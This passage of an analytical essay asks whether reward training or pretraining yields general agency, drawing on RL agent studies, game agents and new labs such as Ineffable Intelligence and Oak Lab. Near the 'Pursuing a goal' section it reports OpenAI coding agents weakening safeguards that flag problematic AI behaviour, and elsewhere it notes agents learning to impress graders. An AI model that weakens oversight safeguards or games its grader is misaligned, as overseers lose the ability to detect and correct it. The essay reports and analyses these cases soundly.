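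In mathematics, starting models often catch up with reward-trained ones when they get enough attempts, but here the trained model stayed ahead on four kinds of multi-turn task as the number of attempts increased. The starting model could plausibly have taken any one of the trained model's actions, but it was very unlikely to produce whole sequences of them. The trained model's successful attempts had an average log-likelihood ratio of about 228, which, assuming natural logarithms, makes them about $10^{99}$ times as probable under the trained model as under the starting one. The ratio is this large partly because it covers the exact wording of the model's reasoning, and the starting model could have succeeded with different wording. Even so, many small changes in probability can add up to behaviour that the starting model would practically never produce.

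Results from small models and simple games may not apply to commercial agents. Mehta and colleagues' much larger model became more efficient with RL, and its median attempt on DeepSWE fell from 150 steps to 98. This drop looks more like avoiding mistakes than repairing them, so Dubois may be right about the models he works on.

### Who taught the model to act?

Some agents do well with no RL of their own. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with both imitation and RL. In the same comparison, daVinci-Dev, which had mid-training and then imitation but no RL, scored 56.1% with 32 billion parameters and 58.5% with 72 billion. Imitation can evidently produce an agent that is nearly as good, though the gap isn't a clean measure of what RL adds, because the systems started from different models and used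 different software.

Whether this proves that prediction is enough, as a supporter of pretraining might argue, depends on whom the model imitates. If a model learns to predict the transcripts of an agent that learned what works over millions of attempts, it picks up behaviour that came from reward, even though the model itself was trained by prediction.

Developers have a strong reason to reuse such transcripts, because producing them takes a lot of computation. Lambert cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training and RL took 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computation in early 2024 and 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that developers keep the records of earlier training runs and use them in later stages, including mid-training. A new model may therefore have learned from an earlier model's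 rewards before its own RL begins.

In a method that Lambert traces to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, the developer makes several copies of one model, uses RL to turn each copy into a specialist in some field, and then trains a final model to match the specialists. DeepSeek V4 and other recent models were also trained this way. The final model may do little trial and error itself in these fields, but it would not have the specialists' skills if they had not been trained with reward.

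*Kimi K2* (2025) describes another source of demonstrations, a system that invents tools, tasks and agents and produces examples of successful tool use on a large scale. Moonshot AI then added RL, so the finished model's score of 65.8 on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show how much the demonstrations and RL each contributed. In *Kimi Researcher*, Moonshot argues that imitation ties an agent to the particular versions of the tools in its examples, while RL teaches it to adapt when they change. Kimi K2.7 Code did improve with two sets of tools that it had never used during training, but nobody compared it with a version trained by imitation.

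An experiment that could divide the credit would have to start with a base model whose pretraining text contained almost no output from reward-trained models, perhaps by using only documents from before late 2022. Researchers would then train copies of it in different ways, on the same tasks:

| Training after pretraining | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| None, only a good prompt and tools | How much agency comes from predicting human text |
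| Copying detailed records of people at work | What imitation of people adds |
| RL | What the model can discover through reward |
| Copying transcripts of the copy trained with RL | How much of that discovery imitation can pass on |

All the copies would need the same tools and a comparable amount of computation. The computation used for RL training would have to count towards the total for any copy that learned from the resulting model. The final test should include kinds of long tasks that none of the copies had been trained on.

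The pretraining-first view would have its best evidence yet if copying people worked as well as RL. If copying worked only with transcripts from the reward-trained copy, then RL would have discovered the behaviour, and prediction would be an efficient way to spread it. The experiment would be hard to run because detailed records of people at work are rare. RL might also fail from this starting point because the model succeeds too rarely at first, and every copy would then need some training on imitating people beforehand.

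Even this wouldn't settle the question for someone who takes the 2021 thesis in its broadest sense. People learned how to work partly by trial and error, so records of their work also contain what they learned from rewards.

### Beyond the tasks they practised

An agent trained on one kind of task could learn to pursue goals in general or only to do that task. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested this by training agents in one environment and moving them to others. In most cases they also improved in the new environments, though by less than in the one where they had trained, but some got worse. After a seven-billion-parameter model was trained in BabyAI, which involves following simple instructions in a grid world, its score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.59 to 10.25.

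The choice of training environment seems to matter. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents did better in new environments when they had trained in ones that gave them a lot of information and required complex planning. Office work may be one such environment. Mehta and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which RL on long office tasks with many tools raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%, although the training included no software engineering. This is some of the best evidence that reward can teach general habits of work, but the gain is modest, and a program could still check the results of the new task.

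OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a broader range of work, estimating how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

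The gap seems to favour the work that is harder to check, so ease of checking is unlikely to explain it. A program can measure whether serving code runs and how fast it is, while deciding that a training run is going wrong may take some judgement. Serving code may just be the harder task. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone. The figures describe finished agents, so they don't show which stage of training made the agents succeed.

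The evidence on open-ended work is less favourable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. They had leading agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness alongside fast overall progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests that required judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The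 second result is easier to interpret because it includes a human score for comparison. Many papers and evaluation ideas by people are also poor, so a fair comparison would give reviewers work by both people and models without saying which was which.

Agents could be improving at open-ended work, but more slowly than at work that a program can check, so some skill may carry over even as the gap grows. But if reward training had taught a fully general skill of pursuing goals, judgement should have improved along with programming, and it seems to have lagged well behind.

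Dubois is more optimistic. He says that OpenAI mostly trained its early reasoning models on problems with known answers and has since applied the same methods to messy, real-world work. He thinks that around December 2025 its models became reliable enough to do a significant part of his colleagues' work. Developers can reward a model for real-world work by having a language model grade it, and *Kimi K2* describes a model that learns partly from judging its own output.

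If this closes the gap, it will support the claim that reward works on open-ended tasks. But it will weaken the claim that rewarding models for mathematics and code is enough to produce general agency, because developers will have had to supply reward for each broad kind of work, as Ord expected. Open-ended work is also hard to grade. Nobody has a reliable automatic test for a promising research idea, and an agent that learns from a grader with poor judgement may learn to impress the grader instead of doing good work.

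### Working longer than in training

A model might also generalise to longer efforts than it made in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), James Tillman, writing for the research organisation Forethought, uses the term "compute extrapolation" for continued improvement when a model spends far more computation on a task than it ever did in training. For example, a model trained with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning would show compute extrapolation if it got still better results with a million.

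Tillman measures from the level $N$ below which 99% of the training computation took place, so that a few unusually long attempts don't distort the result. He then fits a curve $f$ to the model's performance up to $N$ and extends it. If the model's actual performance with a larger amount of computation $C$ is

$$f(N) + p\,\big[f(C) - f(N)\big],$$

then $p$ measures how much of the expected improvement survives. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at $N$, and the curve predicts 70% with ten times as much computation. If it actually reaches 60%, $p$ is 0.5. If it stays at 50%, $p$ is zero.

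He thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 gained little from going past their training limit, and that laboratories began to solve this problem only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. The rise from one to five tasks on SWE-Marathon slightly suggests the same ability, because Mehta and colleagues' training included nothing like its multi-hour builds.

A model that has only memorised routines of a certain length should get stuck on longer tasks. One that can tell what remains to be done, and whether its last step helped, could in principle continue. Compute extrapolation is therefore better evidence of general agency than a high score on familiar tasks. However, some of it may come from software that manages the model's memory or divides the work among several agents. Outsiders can't measure it properly either, because companies don't publish how much computation each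 training task used.

Tillman expects the effect to be strongest where a model can easily recognise progress, as in mathematics or breaking into computer systems. On a vague research question, an agent may work ten times as long without knowing whether it is getting closer to an answer. That would produce the same divide Kapoor and colleagues describe.

### Pursuing a goal and having one

In all these experiments, the agent was given a goal, such as building a feature a user described or writing a working program for a test, and the researchers measured whether it succeeded. The same model would have worked towards something else if given a different instruction. The evidence is therefore about how well models pursue goals they are given.

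A system with goals of its own would favour certain outcomes across many different tasks, and would work towards them even when nobody had asked it to or its instructions conflicted with them. A model could be excellent at long tasks without having such goals, or could have them and be too incompetent to achieve them. Sutton's claim that language models lack goals is hard to maintain for reward-trained agents if he means that they can't pursue a goal competently, but a high score on SWE-Marathon doesn't refute it if he means that they have no goals of their own.

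The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because an agent that pursues a given goal will adopt smaller goals on the way. Kimi K2.7 Code wrote a compressor without being told to, because it needed one. Unwanted behaviour can have the same cause. EconoTimes also mentions an October report in which OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour. An agent might do that because the safeguard got in the way of its assigned job, or because it had a lasting preference for avoiding oversight. To find out which, researchers could give it jobs that the safeguard doesn't obstruct and see whether it still weakens it.

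## Can reward produce general agency without human data?

R1-Zero, Kimi K2.7 Code and other reward-trained language models learned from human text before they received any reward. On the strict reading of "Reward is enough", that text was at most a shortcut, because an agent with random weights should become generally intelligent by trial and error if its world is rich enough. Nobody has published such an agent. The best evidence that one is possible comes from work on games, most of it done at DeepMind between 2017 and 2023.

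### Learning from scratch in games

AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. DeepMind then aimed for broader ability with XLand, a generator of simulated 3D games described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which had to work out hidden rules. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, best known for its result in the building game Minecraft. OpenAI's Video PreTraining, or VPT (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), also played Minecraft, but it first learned from recordings of people playing.

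| System | Environment | Experience | Result | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi and Go | 44, 24 and 140 million games | Beat the strongest programs in each | None: a separate network for each game |
| XLand agents | 3D games with changing goals, maps and players | 200 billion steps for each final agent, over 3.4 million tasks | Some reward on nearly every new game that people could play | New games in XLand |
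| AdA | A later XLand with hidden rules | Billions of steps | Solved new tasks within minutes, about as fast as people | New tasks in the same XLand |
| DreamerV3 | Minecraft | 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play | Found diamonds | None: separate training for each task |
| VPT | Minecraft | 70,000 hours of human video, then over a million ten-minute attempts | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts | Other tasks in Minecraft |

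The closest comparison of training with and without human data is between the original AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate, Go-only predecessor. AlphaGo copied human moves before it played against itself, while AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, write that removing human pretraining raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a simpler search, so removing human pretraining doesn't explain the whole increase.

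A program called AlphaGo Master had nearly the same design as AlphaGo Zero but learned from human games first. DeepMind rated it at 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. A player with a lead of $d$ Elo points should score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

per game on average, which is 0.87 for a lead of 327. AlphaGo Zero in fact won their match 89–11. So less than a quarter of the total gain can have come from dropping human data, and Master also used some hand-made features. But human games clearly weren't necessary, and starting from them may have held the program back a little. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design only to copy human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

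Self-play can leave a program vulnerable in positions it rarely meets, a weakness that took longer to find. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, also learned from self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, mostly by getting it to misjudge large circular groups of stones. The opponent was poor at ordinary Go. KataGo had hardly ever met such positions because it never played that way itself.

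XLand was a more serious attempt at generality. An agent saw the world through a simulated camera and received a goal such as getting a purple cube near a yellow sphere, while other players pursued their own goals. The software kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. The final agents could play hide and seek and capture the flag, which the team had written by hand and kept out of training. In AdA's version, two objects might turn into a third when they touched, and the agent had to discover such rules within a few tries, using its network's memory while its weights stayed fixed.

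That is a kind of general agency, since AdA explored, remembered what happened and changed its plan. But it was confined to one family of worlds. DeepMind counted more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks in AdA's XLand, but they all recombine the same shapes, colours and physics. Learning new tasks within that family is a real skill, but it probably wouldn't help much with very different tasks.

### Two ways to a diamond

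Minecraft is a harder test because people made it for amusement and not for training agents. To get a diamond, a player has to chop wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, dig stone for a better one, smelt iron for a third, and then dig deep underground.

OpenAI's team paid people to play Minecraft for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a network to infer from video which keys the player had pressed. They then used that network to label 70,000 hours of online video, and trained VPT on the labelled video to predict a player's next action, much as a language model predicts the next token. Finally, they trained VPT further with reinforcement learning. When the team tried the same reinforcement learning from random weights, the agent got almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

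VPT's failure from scratch looked like strong evidence that finding diamonds in Minecraft requires a human prior. About six months later, DreamerV3 found diamonds starting from random weights. It learned to predict what would happen in the game and practised mostly inside those predictions, so it learned far more from each real step. Defenders of the 2021 conjecture can always blame the algorithm when reward alone fails, and in VPT's case the algorithm was partly to blame.

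DreamerV3 did have help. It could craft a tool with a single command, while VPT had to drag items around with a mouse, and DreamerV3 could break blocks faster than in the normal game. It also received a reward of +1 for each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond. Those milestones reflect human knowledge about Minecraft, and they matter a great deal because intermediate rewards can make up for a poor prior.

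DreamerV3 doesn't clearly support either camp. It had no human demonstrations, as the strict reading requires, but Hafner and colleagues found that its performance depended mostly on learning to predict its observations and less on the learning signal from rewards. LeCun has recommended roughly this design since 2016.

Since then, much of this line of work has moved towards human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which used ordinary keyboard and mouse controls and learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. Although it never interacted with the real game during training, it got a diamond in 0.7% of attempts. DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), which can play many different 3D games, uses the company's Gemini model. DeepMind's researchers know how to train from scratch better than almost anyone, so these choices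 are some evidence of what is practical, though they don't show that training without human data is impossible.

Some researchers still train agents without human demonstrations. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for a learning rule by trying it out on populations of agents. The resulting rule beat hand-designed ones on Atari games and also worked on games outside the search, though the agents still learned each game separately. Silver and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their conjecture might need algorithms nobody had found yet, and this kind of search is one way to look for them.

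### What Go provides and the world doesn't

A computer can apply the rules of Go exactly and determine who won, and a program can serve as its own opponent. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. At an hour per game, two people would need about 560 years of continuous play to match that. Because its opponent was always about as good as it was, the program always had something to learn.

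The rules are the easiest of these to do without. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) matched AlphaZero while looking ahead with a learned model of each game instead of its rules. But it still needed a program that enforced the rules and let it play millions of times. There is no such program for running a business, nursing a patient or persuading a committee. An agent would have to practise these tasks in the real world, where LeCun expects learning from reward alone to be too slow.

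One reply is to build richer simulators. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a startup that builds simulated jobs for AI agents to practise. DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) can generate a 3D world from a written description. Both still depend partly on human data, since people design the offices and Genie learned from video. A defender of the strict reading could answer that the human knowledge would then be in the environment, not in the agent. This is fair, since Silver and colleagues included libraries and teachers in the environment, but it makes "without human data" a much weaker claim.

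Sutton rejects the reply for a different reason. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed, his former student, defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent can have only rough approximations of it. A simulator is also a small program, so it leaves out nearly everything. Sutton's example is what his interviewers were thinking. This mattered to him because he had been talking to them about investment, but he could not have learned it from any simulator.

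The interviewer Sonya Huang objected that newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers had to build the simulator, then repeatedly find where it differed from real roads and fix it. He asked why the agent couldn't do that itself. He is happy for agents to learn in simulators they have built from their own experience, because they can correct those simulators when a prediction fails.

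Javed's answer works well for roads but less well for computers. A copy of an operating system is a real operating system and costs almost nothing, so an agent can practise programming on it with no gap between simulation and reality. That may be why reward training has done so well in programming. The big world hypothesis is more convincing for people, bodies and markets.

Sutton's own remedy is continual learning, in which an agent keeps changing its weights for as long as it runs. This would let the agent adapt to its particular environment, but it doesn't obviously solve the problem of reaching a first success. An agent that learns from all its experience will still learn nothing about negotiating a contract if it never says anything a person can understand.

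### Less human data, but not none

Some experiments remove human data from one part of training and keep it in another, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) went further in *Absolute Zero*, where the model also makes up its own problems. One language model plays two roles. As proposer it writes small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing a program that fits some examples. As solver it tries to answer them, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. If the solver's average success rate on a puzzle is $s$, the proposer gets the reward

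$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a puzzle that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts, 0.125 for one it gets right in seven of eight, and nothing for an impossible one. The proposer therefore learns to write puzzles that the solver can only just solve. These puzzles substitute for the well-matched opponent that AlphaZero had when it played against itself.

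A seven-billion-parameter programming model trained only on problems it invented gained about 10 points on average across tests of mathematics and code. It slightly outperformed similar models that had trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human code, and it needed to write valid programs from the start. Larger models also gained more, with roughly 6 points for three billion parameters and 13 for fourteen billion, whereas one might expect the weakest model to gain most if self-invented problems could replace pretrained knowledge.

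In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how early in pretraining RL can start to work. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and ran RL on the copies. RL didn't replace any of the pretraining, which continued as usual, so the experiment only shows when RL becomes useful.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, even with eight worked examples in its prompt. RL raised its accuracy to about 18%. After 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as the standard method, which first trains the model to imitate a worked solution to each problem and then uses RL. Both amounts are well below the roughly 20 billion tokens that would make the best use of computation for a model of that size.

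The threshold for a useful prior is evidently lower than many people assumed. It isn't zero, and several of the details support the view that the prior has to cover the task:

- Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed.
- On harder competition problems, RL did less well. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from RL much more than quadrupling the model's size did.
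- Generating more attempts per problem made no difference to the final result.
- How often a copy succeeded before RL was a good predictor of how well it did afterwards.

Four billion tokens is still a lot of text, around three billion words. A person who heard 20,000 words a day would need over 400 years to hear that many. Mathematics also made up a fifth of the pretraining mixture, a far larger share than on the ordinary web.

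Bansal and colleagues also found that RL straight after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model imitated worked solutions first, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They attribute the narrowing of a model's range to imitation. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw the narrowing in models that went directly from pretraining to RL. Those models had probably seen many more worked solutions in pretraining, and Yue and colleagues allowed up to 256 attempts, which gives a base model more chance to catch up. Bansal and colleagues tested models of one and four billion parameters, and say the result needs to be checked at a larger scale.

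Other researchers have added reward to pretraining. In some of the methods that Bansal and colleagues list, a model reasons before each prediction and gets a reward if the reasoning helps it predict the text. This adds RL without reducing the amount of human data, since the reward depends on how well the model predicts human text.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Investors are now funding the strict reading. Silver left Google DeepMind to found a London company called Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round Europe had seen, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (2026). One of its backers, the British government fund Sovereign AI (2026), describes the company's goal as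 agents that discover new knowledge for themselves.

Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia co-led the funding round, describe the plan in the most detail. Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner" that learns everything from its own experience, from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs. The agent would learn without pretraining or imitation, in "a world built to teach it". They hope it will rediscover language, mathematics and science and then go beyond them.

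Silver's successes include AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaStar and AlphaProof, but three of these four systems used human data. AlphaGo and AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players, and AlphaProof began with human proofs and a pretrained language model. Only AlphaZero used the method that Ineffable proposes, and it had a perfect simulator.

Ineffable seems to have published no results yet. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the company had "no product" in June, when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computers. That is normal for a company less than a year old, but it means that Huang and Lin are expressing their hope as investors when they say Silver "is proving" the approach.

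If Ineffable builds a world with lessons in a sensible order, like DreamerV3's milestones, critics can say that human knowledge came in through the environment. A more convincing result would be an agent that started with random weights, learned in that world and then, after modest practice, did useful work in environments its builders hadn't designed, such as ordinary office software. It would be more convincing still if one agent could do this under several quite different rewards.

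Failure would be harder to interpret, because the 2021 paper doesn't specify how much experience is enough. But this team has more money and relevant skill than anyone who has tried before, so if its agents remain as confined to their simulator as AdA was to XLand, supporters will find it harder to blame a lack of effort. The company might also start adding pretrained models to get its agents going. That would be strong evidence against the strict reading, because it would come from the people most committed to that reading, though they might not announce the change.

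### Oak Lab

Sutton is trying a different approach. In July 2026 he and Javed left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab. Cole (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that the lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and that its long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

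Javed admits in the Sequoia interview that today's hardware can't run a trillion-parameter system on 20 watts, since the memory alone would probably use more than that. He expects it to be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton reasoned that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about 100-fold in ten years, so a 2,000-watt version should be possible now. At the same rate, efficiency would improve only tenfold in five years.

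The design comes from Sutton's 2025 talk *The Oak Architecture*. The agent notices a feature of its experience, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns a skill for doing so, learns to predict the skill's results, and then plans with it. A household robot might notice that a room sometimes becomes bright, learn to use the switch without anyone telling it that light switches matter, and later include "turn on the light" as a step in a plan to find its charger.

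All of this requires a network that can keep learning without wrecking what it already knows. Ordinary training updates each weight $w_i$ by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha_i\, g_i,$$

where $g_i$ says which way to move the weight to reduce the error and $\alpha_i$ is the step size. Sutton wants the network to learn a separate $\alpha_i$ for every weight, so that weights holding settled knowledge barely move when something new arrives. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, argue that the usual methods adjust step sizes by rules of thumb and don't check whether the adjustment improves learning.

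His other remedy is continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing a few little-used units with new random ones. Dohare and colleagues (2024), including Sutton, tested it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. As an ordinary network learned a long series of image tasks, it got worse at learning new ones, and its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation prevented this decline. Forgetting old tasks is a separate problem, which Sutton calls "totally curable", though he hasn't yet shown the cure in a large model.

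Oak Lab's first research post, described in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), compares a method called NetworkIDBD with standard gradient descent. This comparison tests a learning algorithm, which is still far from producing an agent that pursues goals in the world.

Sutton told Sequoia's interviewers that fluent use of language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He called language models an amazing breakthrough and objected only to treating them as all of intelligence. He didn't explain the figure, and it's hard to see how anyone could check it. It also covers only skill with language, not what an agent such as Kimi K2.7 Code learned from reward.

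Oak Lab may not be testing the strict reading. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, one of Oak's principles is that the agent starts with no specific knowledge. But in the Sequoia interview, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed said he has no objection to any amount of pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Javed doesn't think the new algorithms would work on an existing model, because they have to learn how to learn from the beginning, but he would be willing to train a new foundation model with them.

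If Oak Lab pretrains such a model on human text and it then keeps improving for months from its own experience, that would vindicate Sutton's complaint about frozen weights. It would fit the loose reading of "Reward is enough" but neither support nor undermine the strict one. The strict reading would gain support only if an agent began with no human data and built up its own abstractions until it could handle tasks as varied as those of today's language-model agents. Silver and Sutton can't both be right about simulators. If Ineffable's agent learns something broad in an artificial world and can use it outside that world, then Sutton has underestimated what an agent can learn in a small world.
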